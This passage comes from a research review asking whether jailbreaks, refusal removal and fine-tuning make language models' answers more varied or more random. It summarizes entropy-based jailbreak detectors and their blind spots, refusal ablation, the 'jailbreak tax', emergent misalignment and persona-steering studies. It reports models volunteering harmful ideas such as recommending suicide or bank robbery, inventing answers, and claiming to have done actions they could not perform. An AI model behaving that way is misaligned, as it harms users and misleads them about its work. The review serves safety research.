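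With open-ended prompts, a small number of draws can hide a change in variety. Five draws from 10 equally likely answers give 4.1 different answers on average, and five draws from 20 give 4.5, so a doubling of variety would be hard to see. With 50 draws, the averages are 9.9 and 18.5. A good test would include prompts that the aligned model usually, sometimes and never refuses, and would report the variety of compliant answers separately from refusals. It would also need a model with random weight edits as a control, and a quality check so that incoherent text did not count as variety.

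All of these experiments need the model's weights, which the developers of closed frontier models don't release. Ku and colleagues say they left out closed models such as Claude for this reason, and Arditi and colleagues caution that their findings may not extend to the best proprietary systems. The models in the variety comparisons have at most 120 billion weights, and the three in the survey moved in different directions, so they offer little basis for predicting what a closed model would do. A developer could run the comparison internally. Outsiders can fine-tune some closed models through the developer's paid service, and Arditi and colleagues cite a 2023 paper on removing GPT-4's protections this way. But fine-tuning adds new data, which may itself change variety. Without fine-tuning, outsiders can vary only what they send to the model, so they would have to study jailbreak prompts.

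## Are a model's outputs more random when a jailbreak prompt succeeds?

A jailbreak prompt does not change a model's weights, so any change in its answers comes from the text added to the conversation. Two studies of jailbreak defences measured the model's uncertainty under such prompts, and both found that it was higher when the jailbreak worked. However, one study compared jailbroken replies with replies to harmless requests, while the other compared them with refusals.

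### Uncertainty in the first ten tokens

In *Detection of Adversarial Prompts with Model Predictive Entropy*, Rubenbauer, Steindl and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 50 harmless requests, 50 plainly harmful ones, and 50 harmful ones with jailbreak text added. Each model wrote ten tokens, always taking the most likely next token.

Some tokens matter little to the meaning of a reply, so the score gives more weight to the ones that matter most. Let $R_i$ be one minus the similarity between the sentence with token $i$ and the sentence without it, and let $p_i$ be the probability the model gave to that token. The score is

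$$S = -\sum_i w_i \log p_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{R_i}{\sum_j R_j}$$

For example, if a reply has two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.3, weighting them equally gives a score of 0.65. If removing the second token changes the meaning three times as much as removing the first, the second token gets three times the weight and the score rises to 0.93.

This score is the average surprise of the tokens the model wrote, though Rubenbauer and colleagues call it a weighted entropy. The model always chose its most likely token, and the surprise of that token can't exceed the entropy at that step. A high score therefore still indicates uncertainty about the next token.

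The table shows the average score over the middle half of the prompts in each group. The last two columns show how often the model complied, based on a search for typical refusal phrases.

| Model | Harmless | Plain harmful | With jailbreak text | Complied, plain harmful | Complied, with jailbreak text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.42 | 0% | 94% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.44 | 0% | 100% |
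| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.16 | 0.23 | 1.22 | 6% | 100% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.74 | 0% | 94% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.59 | 62% | 100% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill 8B | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.81 | 94% | 100% |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.16 | 86% | 96% |
| Falcon3 7B | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0% | 0% |

In six of the eight models, the score was three to eight times as high on jailbreak text as on harmless requests. For Llama 3 8B, it rose from 0.15 to 0.44, which means the typical probability of the top token fell from 86% to 64%. For Llama 3.1 8B, that probability fell from 85% to 30%.

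The score separates the groups well enough to help detect successful jailbreaks. Rubenbauer and colleagues set the threshold so that a quarter of the harmless prompts exceeded it. On Llama 3 8B, this flagged every successful jailbreak, and those made up 72% of all flagged prompts. The gap may be somewhat smaller in ordinary use. On the prompts Llama 3 8B answered from a larger collection of 2,000, the average score was 0.24 instead of 0.15.

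### Entropy of refusals and harmful answers

In *SAFETY INSTINCTS*, Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) measured the ordinary entropy of the next token, averaged over the whole reply. They made 1,000 jailbreak attempts on four aligned models and compared refusals with harmful replies. They then trained the models to prefer low-entropy answers. The last two columns show how often each model resisted a jailbreak before and after this training, averaged over 20 jailbreak methods.

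| Model | Entropy of refusals (nats) | Entropy of harmful answers (nats) | Resisted before | Resisted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.477 | 1.161 | 84.3% | 99.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.668 | 1.158 | 95.6% | 100.0% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.911 | 1.413 | 84.7% | 98.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.651 | 1.016 | 82.8% | 99.9% |

Llama 3.1 8B has about 1.6 effective next tokens at each step when it refuses and about 3.2 when it gives a harmful answer. The two groups still overlap a good deal. If entropy followed a bell curve of equal width in each group, a randomly chosen harmful answer would have higher entropy than a randomly chosen refusal about 76% of the time in Llama 3.1 8B and about 66% of the time in Llama 3.2 3B.

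The comparison doesn't include harmless answers. Refusals tend to be repetitive, as the section on safety training explained, so almost any real answer might have higher entropy than a refusal. Shen and colleagues' figures show that refusals are unusually predictable, but not whether harmful answers are less predictable than ordinary ones.

The training method needs no labels. The model writes four answers to each prompt, and training makes the answers with below-average entropy more likely. Suppose a model refuses once, with an entropy of 0.5, and complies three times, with entropies of 1.1, 1.2 and 1.2. The refusal's entropy is 1.7 standard deviations below the group's average, so training makes refusal more likely even though no label marks it as safe. The prompts came from a safety dataset, so the models had many occasions to refuse.

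After 30 training steps, general ability had mostly held steady or improved a little. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, went from 49.0% to 51.2% on a set of competition mathematics problems and from 59.1% to 61.0% on a coding test. With longer training, which drove entropy down further, mathematics scores rose and then fell, and the models began to refuse some harmless questions. When Shen and colleagues weakened the penalty that keeps the trained model close to the original, resistance to jailbreaks reached 99.7%, but the score on a general reasoning test fell by 5.6 points and the coding score by 3.7.

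They also ran the training in reverse, rewarding high entropy. Llama 3.1 8B resisted only 72.1% of jailbreaks after this training, and its mathematics score fell to 45.3%. Qwen2.5 3B resisted 76.3%, and its mathematics score fell from 66.3% to 56.2%. Training Qwen on random rewards also lowered its mathematics score, to 60.7%, so roughly half the drop may have come from the training process itself rather than the entropy reward. Random rewards hardly changed Llama's mathematics score. More randomness thus came with fewer refusals and more mistakes, which is some evidence against the idea that it would make the models more exploratory.

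### Unusual text

The simplest alternative explanation for the higher uncertainty is that jailbreak prompts are unusual text. Unfamiliar text might make a model's next-token predictions less certain even when it has nothing to do with safety.

Rubenbauer and colleagues' results rule out the strongest version of this explanation, that strange text always raises uncertainty above its level on harmless requests. Falcon3 refused every jailbreak prompt, and its uncertainty score was 0.09, less than half its score on harmless requests. Vicuna complied almost every time and also scored slightly lower than on harmless requests. The researchers had expected something like this for Vicuna because they believe the increase in uncertainty is a by-product of safety training, and Vicuna has had little of it.

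But two other rows suggest that the jailbreak text itself raises the score. The DeepSeek model complied with 94% of the plain harmful requests and scored only 0.16 on them. Adding jailbreak text raised compliance by just six points but raised the score to 0.81. The model refused so few plain requests that losing those refusals can hardly explain the increase. Mistral shows a similar pattern. It complied with most plain harmful requests and scored 0.14 on them, compared with 0.59 when jailbreak text was added. The compliance figures are rough, because Mistral has no standard refusal phrase and the DeepSeek model normally reasons in writing before it answers, so a refusal might come too late for the search to find.

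A fair test would put the same jailbreak text around harmless questions. If uncertainty rose as much as it did with harmful questions, the jailbreak text alone could explain the increase, without any effect from harm or refusal. Rubenbauer and colleagues did not include this control.

Shen and colleagues' comparison is stronger here because the refusals and the harmful answers both came from jailbreak attempts, so the mere presence of strange text can't explain the difference between them. Strange text could still contribute if the prompts that succeeded were stranger than the ones that failed, which is possible because the attempts used many different methods.

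Text can affect entropy without any conflict over safety. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues, 2026) measured three models' uncertainty about each next token of a prompt as they read it. Two of the models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 7B, were base models with no safety training. Average entropy was an unreliable guide to whether a prompt was harmful. Given one harmful and one harmless prompt chosen at random, it ranked the harmful one higher 62% of the time in Gemma, 67% in Llama and 89% in Qwen3 8B, compared with 50% for guessing.

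The trend in entropy over the prompt was more informative in Llama and Gemma. However, when Nikolenko and colleagues substituted harmless prompts written to resemble harmful ones, their best measure of that trend did worse than guessing in all three models. They conclude that the trend reflects how a prompt is built, not whether it is harmful. Their harmful prompts were mostly direct requests, and they did not check how the models would reply, so the study is better evidence of how text affects entropy than of what happens in successful jailbreaks.

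### A model divided between refusing and complying

A jailbreak might also leave a model near the boundary between refusing and complying. In *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection*, Luo and Gowda (2026) found that the share of prompts with at least one harmful reply rose as they sampled more replies per prompt. They tested small models and used simple rules to judge the replies, but the result fits the idea that a model can refuse a request on one try and comply on the next.

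Rubenbauer and colleagues' compliance rates can't show whether a model's responses to the same prompt would be split between complying and refusing. Their test always selected the most likely token, so a model that was only slightly more likely to comply than refuse at every step would comply every time, even though it would often refuse under ordinary sampling.

However, a single choice between refusing and complying adds too little entropy to explain the measurements. It adds at most $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats, to the entropy of the whole reply, which is about 0.007 nats per token in a 100-token reply. Shen and colleagues found gaps of 0.365 to 0.684 nats per token between refusals and harmful answers.

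Shen and colleagues found that entropy stayed high throughout the harmful answers, which also doesn't fit the idea that the uncertainty comes from one decision at the start. If it did, entropy should fall once the opening words had settled the matter. Rubenbauer and colleagues scored Llama 3 8B on both ten and 250 tokens, and the average under jailbreak prompts was almost the same, at 0.44 for ten tokens and 0.45 for 250. Uncertainty limited to the opening words would have produced a lower average over the longer reply.

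A model might instead have some chance of switching back to a refusal at many points in its answer. Shen and colleagues propose a similar explanation, in which well-practised refusals conflict with unfamiliar harmful answers. In support, they found that entropy was lowest at words such as "cannot" and "illegal" and highest at words such as "sure" and "steps". This is suggestive, but they did not measure how much probability the model gave to refusing at those points, so the uncertainty could equally have been among several ways of complying.

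### Uncertain tokens and varied answers

Even if the jailbreak did cause the uncertainty, the answers may vary only in wording.

The DeepSeek model's results suggest that uncertainty and variety can diverge widely. Its uncertainty scores under jailbreak prompts had a lower quartile, average and upper quartile of 0.81, so at least half of the 50 requests had the same score to two decimal places. The most likely reason is that the model began every reply with the same ten tokens. With ordinary sampling it might have begun in several ways, but a high score evidently doesn't require replies that differ from one request to another.

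The DeepSeek model's result also depends on how the tokens are weighted. Rubenbauer and colleagues tried a simpler detector that gave every token equal weight, and it caught none of that model's successful jailbreaks. The model's replies were apparently unpredictable at a few tokens that mattered to the meaning and fairly predictable elsewhere. On the four Llama models, the simpler detector caught just as many jailbreaks as the weighted one, so the finding is more robust for those models.

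Neither study sampled many answers to the same jailbreak prompt and compared their content, so neither can show that whole answers became more varied. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026) describes an attempt at automated research that aimed to detect jailbreaks in roughly this way, by grouping a model's replies by meaning and computing the entropy over the groups. The project later focused on a "consistency confound", with the revised hypothesis that most of the jailbreaks the method missed would have near-duplicate replies, falling into one or two groups. If that is right, some successful jailbreaks produce very uniform answers.

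### The cost in accuracy

Telling exploration from randomness requires checking whether the answers are correct, which is hard for harmful requests. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by making models refuse harmless questions with known answers. They could then apply a jailbreak and mark the replies right or wrong.

They tested models on school and competition mathematics and multiple-choice biology questions, and made the models refuse in three ways. They instructed some models not to answer questions on the subject and fine-tuned others on examples of refusal. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they rewrote mathematics problems to mention subjects such as bombs, so that the model's existing safety training would lead it to refuse. Odd wording could itself cause mistakes, so they also wrote odd but harmless versions, such as ones about unicorns, and kept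 only the problems whose harmless version the model solved.

The jailbreak tax is the share of the original accuracy that a jailbreak costs:

$$\text{tax} = \frac{A_{\text{original}} - A_{\text{jailbroken}}}{A_{\text{original}}}$$

Here $A_{\text{jailbroken}}$ is the accuracy on the questions the jailbroken model answered. Leaving out refusals separates the quality of the answers from how often the jailbreak works.

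The largest relative drop in accuracy was 92%, on mathematics. One jailbreak reduced Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy on the school problems by 91%, from 93.9% to about 8%. Claude 3.5 Haiku's accuracy fell by up to 26%. Other jailbreaks reduced accuracy by almost nothing, and a jailbreak's success rate was a poor predictor of how much accuracy fell.

In the experiments by Nikolić and colleagues, particular jailbreak prompts made the models less accurate, but losing the refusals did not in itself do so. Accuracy returned to its original level when they directly reversed the instruction to refuse, and fine-tuning the refusals away preserved most of it. This makes it more plausible that the text of a prompt, rather than the absence of refusal, accounts for some of the uncertainty in the other two studies.

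The tax may also depend on the model. Nikolić and colleagues found that it was no smaller in larger Llama models, but in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that it shrank as Claude models became more capable. Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its performance on science benchmarks across 28 jailbreaks, while Opus 4.6 with maximum reasoning lost 7.7%. For each jailbreak, they counted only the best of ten ways of asking, which lowers the measured losses.

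A high jailbreak tax, meaning a large loss of accuracy after a jailbreak, could easily be mistaken for greater variety. For example, a model might solve a problem 94% of the time and otherwise give one of three wrong numbers, each equally often, for about 1.3 effective answers. After a jailbreak, it might be right 8% of the time and spread the rest evenly over 23 wrong numbers, for about 24 effective answers. Its output would be far more random but no more exploratory. If it instead gave the same wrong number 92% of the time, accuracy would fall just as far, but it would still have about 1.3 effective answers. Nikolić and colleagues measured accuracy but not spread, so their results fit either case.

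## Do jailbroken models give unusual answers to ordinary questions?

By the earlier calculation, removing refusals should hardly change answers to ordinary questions, so an odd answer must come from something else that changed at the same time. These other changes range from very minor to severely damaging, depending on how the refusals were removed. When default outputs do shift, the evidence points more often to a new recurring pattern than to a wider range of answers.

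### Accepting harmful requests and volunteering harmful ideas

The best-known comparison is *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025). Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The resulting model gave hostile or dangerous answers to open-ended questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world or how to make money quickly. As a control, they fine-tuned another copy of GPT-4o to accept harmful requests. This jailbroken copy accepted far more harmful requests than the insecure-code model did but was much less likely to give hostile answers to ordinary questions.

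A jailbroken model that explains how to rob a bank is doing what the user asked, whereas a model that suggests robbing a bank to someone who is short of money has supplied the harmful idea itself. Training can make a model much more likely to comply with harmful requests without changing how often it suggests harmful ideas in answer to ordinary questions.

Removing a model's refusals can leave its judgement of harmful requests intact. In *Behind Harmful Compliance*, Kabir and Tiganj (2026) compared versions of Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B that had lost their refusals through fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or refusal ablation. The versions trained with reinforcement learning complied with nearly every harmful request, but when asked to assess the same requests, they rated them as policy violations about as strongly as the original models did.

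The closest thing to a second jailbroken control is a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI never trained to refuse. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) asked it 44 of Betley and colleagues' questions, and 7% of its answers showed malice or promoted illegal or unethical acts. About half of these answers recommended suicide to someone who had asked a harmless question about a problem in their life, and most of the rest were unrequested insults or reckless instructions.

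This model did offer harmful ideas without being asked, but only of the few kinds it had learned to supply on request. Half of 7% is equivalent to giving such an answer every time on about 1.5 of the 44 questions. That would fit a strong new tendency on a handful of questions and normal answers on the rest. The model also differs from a jailbroken one because it didn't refuse requests to begin with.

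Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned both this model and the ordinary GPT-4o on wrong advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. Both became broadly misaligned to a similar degree. For instance, when asked for ways to make money quickly, an ordinary GPT-4o trained on bad car advice suggested bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. The similar results with and without safety training are further evidence that refusing harmful requests is separate from volunteering harmful answers.

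Later studies have mostly compared misaligned models with copies fine-tuned on harmless data. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, used eight of the open-ended questions and had GPT-4o score the answers from 0 to 100 for alignment. GPT-4.1 scored 93.3 before fine-tuning, 93.6 after fine-tuning on secure code and 41.9 after fine-tuning on insecure code. GPT-4o's scores, in the same order, were 93.2, 95.7 and 67.7. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) tested 104 harmless fine-tunes and found almost no average shift toward misalignment. The one clear exception was a Ministral model trained on secure code.

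These controls show that fine-tuning alone seldom produces hostile answers, but not how a jailbroken model behaves. The evidence for that comparison still comes mainly from Betley and colleagues' experiment. The effect is also less general than it first appeared. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reproduced it in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that it depended on seemingly minor properties of the training data.

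A misalignment score captures only some kinds of unusual answers. Wang and colleagues' grader did not count strange answers as misaligned unless they were malicious or illegal, so a jailbroken model could score zero and still answer many questions in unusual ways.

### Ordinary tests on models that no longer refuse

Kabir and Tiganj gave their models a broader set of harmless tests. The table shows scores on TruthfulQA, everyday moral judgements and grade-school mathematics. The last column shows how often a model made up an answer to a question about something that doesn't exist.

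| Model and version | TruthfulQA | Moral judgements | Mathematics | Invented answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, original | 62.9% | 72.3% | 83.8% | 60.8% |
| Qwen, refusal-ablated | 60.2% | 68.1% | 84.7% | 75.5% |
| Qwen, reinforcement learning | 60.0% | 72.7% | 83.7% | 98.8% |
| Qwen, fine-tuned | 45.9% | 55.1% | 74.6% | 96.8% |
| Llama, original | 55.0% | 70.8% | 76.9% | 16.0% |
| Llama, refusal-ablated | 50.8% | 66.9% | 77.0% | 12.5% |
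| Llama, reinforcement learning | 45.0% | 62.1% | 77.5% | 97.0% |
| Llama, fine-tuned | 41.4% | 52.2% | 2.4% | 98.3% |

All of these versions complied with most harmful requests, but they answered ordinary questions very differently. Refusal ablation lowered each model's score by about four points on moral judgements and by slightly more or less than that on TruthfulQA. Fine-tuning had much larger effects, but the fine-tuned Llama could hardly do arithmetic anymore, so its moral answers are weak evidence about its values.

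The Llama model trained with reinforcement learning kept its mathematical ability, but its score on moral judgement fell by 8.7 points and its score on a separate test of recognising virtues and vices fell from 87.0% to 70.2%. Some of this decline may be general damage, because the model also lost between one and six points on tests of everyday reasoning and science.

The largest change on harmless questions is in invented answers, which rose from 16% to 97% in Llama after reinforcement learning. Rewarding the model for always complying seems to have taught it to accept any premise, and it also claimed to have carried out actions it couldn't perform. Losing refusals doesn't necessarily cause this, since the refusal-ablated Llama invented answers slightly less often than the original. A little further training that rewarded Llama for admitting its limits cut the rate to 2%, and the model still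 complied with most harmful requests.

Personality questionnaires gave a similar ordering. Fine-tuning shifted the average scores most in both models. The refusal-ablated Llama stayed close to the original on the Big Five, a standard set of personality traits, while the Llama trained with reinforcement learning moved further on the "dark triad" of narcissism, manipulativeness and psychopathy. Kabir and Tiganj trained each version only once, so chance differences between training runs could explain some of the smaller gaps.

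*Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (2024) tested models on moral dilemmas about whose lives to save. After refusal was removed from four open models, their choices came closer to people's. This may not reflect a change in preferences, because the original models often declined to choose, which left fewer choices to compare with people's.

### The assistant as one character among many

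On one account, a jailbreak might shift a model's default outputs by changing which character it plays. A base model learns in pretraining to continue text by many kinds of speaker, so it can imitate many characters. Post-training then settles it into one of them, a helpful assistant. A jailbreak may work by moving the model to a different character who doesn't mind the request.

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for this inside Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They instructed each model to play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and to answer the same 240 questions in each. They recorded the network's internal activity during the answers and averaged it for each role. They then did the same for the model answering as itself. The axis is the difference between the two averages:

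$$v = \bar a_{\text{assistant}} - \bar a_{\text{roles}}$$

Here $\bar a_{\text{assistant}}$ is the average activity for the default assistant and $\bar a_{\text{roles}}$ is the average over the roles that the model fully adopted. This direction closely matched the one along which the roles differed most from each other. Evaluators, reviewers and consultants were near the assistant's end, and bards, ghosts and tricksters were at the other.

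To test whether the axis affects behaviour, Lu and colleagues added a multiple of $v$ to the models' activity while the models were writing. Pushing the models away from the assistant made them adopt assigned roles more completely. For example, when Qwen was playing an economist and was asked where it came from, it normally named its developer, but after a moderate push it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. After a strong push, models often wrote mystical, theatrical prose regardless of their role.

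Prompts that assigned models a harmful character produced harmful answers on 65% to 89% of attempts, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same questions alone. Pushing the models toward the assistant made these answers much rarer. Position on the axis only moderately predicted harm. The angel and demon characters were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

In one conversation, Lu and colleagues had Qwen play an information broker who helped with insider trading, and its activity moved away from the assistant persona. Plain requests for explanations gradually brought it back. By the end, it refused a new harmful request on half of the attempts, although it had consistently complied earlier. Across thousands of simulated messages, the latest user message predicted the model's position well, and practical questions kept it near the assistant persona. A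 jailbreak prompt of this kind may therefore affect answers to everyday questions less than answers to harmful ones, because everyday questions move the model back toward that persona.

### A replaced default or a wider range

Under the persona account, a jailbreak might replace the assistant with another character whose answers are just as predictable, or it might stop the model from keeping to any one character, so that its answers vary across many. These two outcomes look alike in a single reply.

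Suppose a question has eleven possible answers, and the original model gives its default 90% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time. Under replacement, a different answer gets the 90%. Under release, the old default might fall to 40% and each other answer might rise to 6%.

| Imaginary model | Answers that differ from the old default | Effective number of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10% | 1.7 |
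| Default replaced | 99% | 1.7 |
| Released from default | 60% | 7.8 |

The replaced model gives more unusual answers than the released one and has no more variety than the original.

A new character can also replace the assistant in only some of the model's answers. Switching between the two adds entropy, as switching between refusing and answering does. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports misaligned answers at rates between 17% and 35% in four models. If those rates held on every question, and the two characters were equally varied but never gave the same answer, switching between them would multiply the effective number of answers by 1.6 to 1.9. Measured variety would rise even though neither character's answers were more varied than the original assistant's.

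Several findings resemble replacement. Wang and colleagues compared the internal activity of GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning on bad advice. The feature that most strongly controlled misalignment responds to morally questionable characters in ordinary text and responds strongly to jailbreak prompts that assign a persona. Amplifying it in the original model produced answers in the style of a comic villain. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* similarly found that features linked to jailbreaks, sarcasm and role-play became more active, while those linked to refusal and the assistant's identity became less active.

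The invented answers in Kabir and Tiganj's study also fit replacement. When asked about something nonexistent, the original Llama had about 1.5 effective choices between accepting and rejecting the premise. After reinforcement learning, the jailbroken model had about 1.1, so it varied less on that decision. These figures pool all the questions, and the inventions might still have varied a great deal.

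Lu and colleagues measured which character the model adopted, but not how widely its answers varied. Their averages don't show this either, because a model that averages halfway along the axis might play one intermediate character every time or alternate between two extremes. The shared mystical style after a strong push looks more like a new default than a wider range, at least in tone.

The best evidence of greater spread comes from Costa and Vicente, though their models were misaligned, not jailbroken. They had four models answer a 30-item questionnaire about moral values while playing each of 100 characters, and repeated every question ten times. This separates differences between characters from differences between attempts by the same character, which the Taiwanese survey figures combined.

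After fine-tuning on insecure code, differences between characters rose by 70% on average, and differences between attempts roughly quadrupled. Fine-tuning on secure code also increased differences between attempts, to about two and a half times their original size, so much of the added instability came from fine-tuning in general. But the insecure-code models changed their answers by larger amounts than the secure-code models did. In GPT-4o, the ten answers to a question differed by at least four points on the six-point scale in 109 of 3,000 cases after fine-tuning on insecure code, compared with 2 after secure code and none before fine-tuning.

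The models also used less of the scale. GPT-4o gave the highest or lowest rating 19% of the time originally, 48% after training on secure code and 73% after training on insecure code. Its answers became cruder and less repeatable, much like those of the imaginary model that returned only 0 or 10 and looked varied only when measured by standard deviation.

The sampling temperature of 0.1 limits what the repeated answers can show. If two options had chances of 45% and 55% at a temperature of 1, the less likely one would appear only about 12% of the time at 0.1. With chances of 30% and 70%, it would almost never appear. The extra changes of answer therefore show that the misaligned models were more often close to a tie between ratings, but not how widely they would spread their answers at an ordinary temperature.

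Costa and Vicente argue that the insecure-code models partly lost their ability to tell characters apart, rather than changing character. When they told the original models to play toxic characters, ratings for care and fairness dropped, but in the insecure-code models those ratings stayed high. Inside Qwen3, the activity produced by 1,000 character descriptions also varied along fewer independent directions than before, with about 10% fewer at the last layer. If they are right, moving a model off its default can leave it with less varied alternatives. That result comes from one training run, and no one has shown that it applies to jailbreaks.

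Refusal-ablated models may hardly change in character. Most of Kabir and Tiganj's scores for them stayed near the original's, and the two copies of edited Gemma 4 described earlier drifted into the same blissful farewells as the unedited pair. The higher token entropy under adversarial prompts isn't evidence about ordinary questions, since those prompts all asked for something harmful.

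## Can a model give more varied answers and still refuse harmful requests?

If training can make an assistant's answers more varied without making it refuse fewer harmful requests, then refusal was not what limited that variety. Several groups have increased variety by means unrelated to refusal, but few checked whether the model still refused harmful requests afterwards. Olmo 3's RL-Zero models kept 93% of the base model's variety, but they can't settle the question because they skipped the training stages with the data from which the other models learned to refuse.

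### A different loss for fine-tuning

In *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026) measured variety and refusal in the same models. They attribute the drop in variety during supervised fine-tuning to the model learning too little from rare patterns in the new data and forgetting some of what it learned in pretraining. Their remedy is a new loss function, the quantity that training tries to reduce.

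In the table, $p$ is the model's probability for the next token in the training example, and $\tilde p$ is that token's probability after sharpening the model's distribution at a temperature $\beta$ below 1.

| Loss | Value for one token | Intended effect |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | $-\log p$ | The standard loss, which keeps pushing $p$ toward 1 |
| GEM | $-\beta \log \tilde p$ | Less pressure toward full confidence, so the model forgets less |
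| Focal | $-(1-p)^{\gamma} \log p$ | More weight on tokens that the model predicts poorly |
| TOFU | $-g(p)\,\beta \log \tilde p$ | Both of these effects |

The original formula for GEM looks different, but Klypa and Cherednichenko prove that it changes the model's weights in the same way. Suppose one word comes next in 95% of training examples and a second word in the other 5%. A model that fits these examples perfectly under cross-entropy gives the second word a probability of 5%. With $\beta = 0.8$, a perfect fit gives it 8.7%, because only the sharpened distribution has to match the data.

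TOFU, the new loss, multiplies this by a weight taken from the focal loss:

$$g(p) = (1-p)^{\gamma} - \gamma\, p\,(1-p)^{\gamma-1}\log p$$

With $\gamma = 3$, the chosen value, the weight is 1.29 for a token to which the model gives a probability of 0.1 and 0.004 for one to which it gives 0.9. Training therefore does little to further raise the probability of tokens the model already predicts well.

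Six general models were fine-tuned on Alpaca, a set of about 52,000 instructions with answers, and ten answers were sampled per prompt. On a story-completion task, the OLMo 2 base model had a Self-BLEU of 12.3 on a scale of 0 to 100, where lower means more varied. Self-BLEU was 24.5 after fine-tuning with cross-entropy and 11.9 after fine-tuning with TOFU. A judge model rated the quality of the stories 3.7 out of 5 for the base model, 4.8 with cross-entropy and 4.6 with TOFU. TOFU thus kept the base model's variety of wording and achieved most of the quality improvement seen with cross-entropy.

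OLMo 2 was a base model that did not already refuse requests, so we can test whether this fine-tuning weakens refusals only on Qwen3 8B and Phi-4 14B, which refused some requests beforehand. The next table gives their Self-BLEU on short everyday prompts and their attack success rate, which here means the share of plainly harmful requests from the Malicious Instruct and HarmBench benchmarks that a model did not refuse.

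| Model and loss | Self-BLEU | Not refused, Malicious Instruct | Not refused, HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, cross-entropy | 44.9 | 54.4% | 82.2% |
| Qwen3, focal | 29.2 | 54.3% | 79.2% |
| Qwen3, GEM | 29.5 | 61.9% | 83.4% |
| Qwen3, TOFU | 24.1 | 56.8% | 79.5% |
| Phi-4, cross-entropy | 46.6 | 49.3% | 79.4% |
| Phi-4, focal | 28.9 | 52.8% | 81.2% |
| Phi-4, GEM | 27.5 | 56.7% | 82.2% |
| Phi-4, TOFU | 21.8 | 52.4% | 81.7% |

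Compared with cross-entropy, TOFU roughly halved Self-BLEU and raised attack success by an average of 1.3 points over the four comparisons. Attack success on Malicious Instruct rose by 2.4 points in Qwen3 and 3.1 in Phi-4, so Klypa and Cherednichenko slightly overstate the result when they say that TOFU caused no increase in the guarded models. However, each benchmark had only 100 prompts, and differences of that size could be due to chance.

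GEM raised attack success on Malicious Instruct by more than seven points in both models. Yet in Qwen3, the focal loss gave almost the same variety as GEM with no increase in attack success, and TOFU gave more variety than GEM with a smaller increase. If variety itself weakened refusals, TOFU should have raised attack success the most.

The answers varied more in meaning as well as in wording. NoveltyBench, a benchmark of prompts with many good answers, uses a classifier to count how many of ten answers differ in meaning. For Qwen3, the count rose from 6.5 with cross-entropy to 7.9 with TOFU, and for Phi-4 it rose from 5.8 to 7.5.

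This is the best evidence that variety and refusal can change independently, but it comes from models that often failed to refuse. Even with the standard loss, they failed to refuse about half the prompts in one benchmark and four-fifths in the other. The detailed results give no rates from before fine-tuning, so they don't show how much the Alpaca data had already reduced refusals. A model that refuses nearly all harmful requests has more refusals to lose, so its results might differ.

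Klypa and Cherednichenko tested another loss, λ-PR, which produced by far the most variety. But its quality scores on the short prompts were 2.0 to 2.6, compared with 3.8 to 4.3 for cross-entropy, and they left it out of the safety tests.

In mathematics, TOFU's extra variety was partly useful. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model fine-tuned with TOFU solved 88.0% of GSM8K problems at least once in 16 attempts, compared with 81.7% for the same model fine-tuned with cross-entropy. However, its average attempt was right less often, at 46.8% against 60.1%. The TOFU version ran at a temperature of 0.3 and the cross-entropy version at 1.0, so the loss function isn't the only difference between them.

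### Training on random numbers

A model can also learn to give random answers on request. In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 12 post-trained models on prompts for one random number from a named probability distribution, such as a Gaussian with a given mean and spread.

One version of the training uses exact targets. It lists the valid answers, gives each its correct probability, and uses these to calculate the target probability of every next token. For a uniform choice from 0 to 10, if the model writes 10 as the digits "1" and "0", the first token should be "1" with probability 2/11, because both 1 and 10 start that way. After "1", the answer should end half the time and continue with "0" the other half. Training then reduces the divergence $D_{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi)$ between these targets $q$ and the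 model's probabilities $\pi$. This is the same direction as in pretraining, and it heavily penalizes leaving out any valid answer. The other version, which worked about as well, draws numbers from the distribution and trains the model to reproduce them.

The models' samples came much closer to the target on 12 kinds of distribution absent from training. More surprisingly, the effect carried over to words. Baldelli and colleagues collected 100 answers to each of 102 requests for things like a random city or animal. The table shows three measures before and after training with exact targets: the share of distinct answers, NoveltyBench's utility score (which rewards answers that are both distinct and good), and a combined score on five short capability tests.

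| Model | Different answers | NoveltyBench utility | General capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 10.9% → 49.1% | 3.39 → 4.10 | 0.68 → 0.72 |
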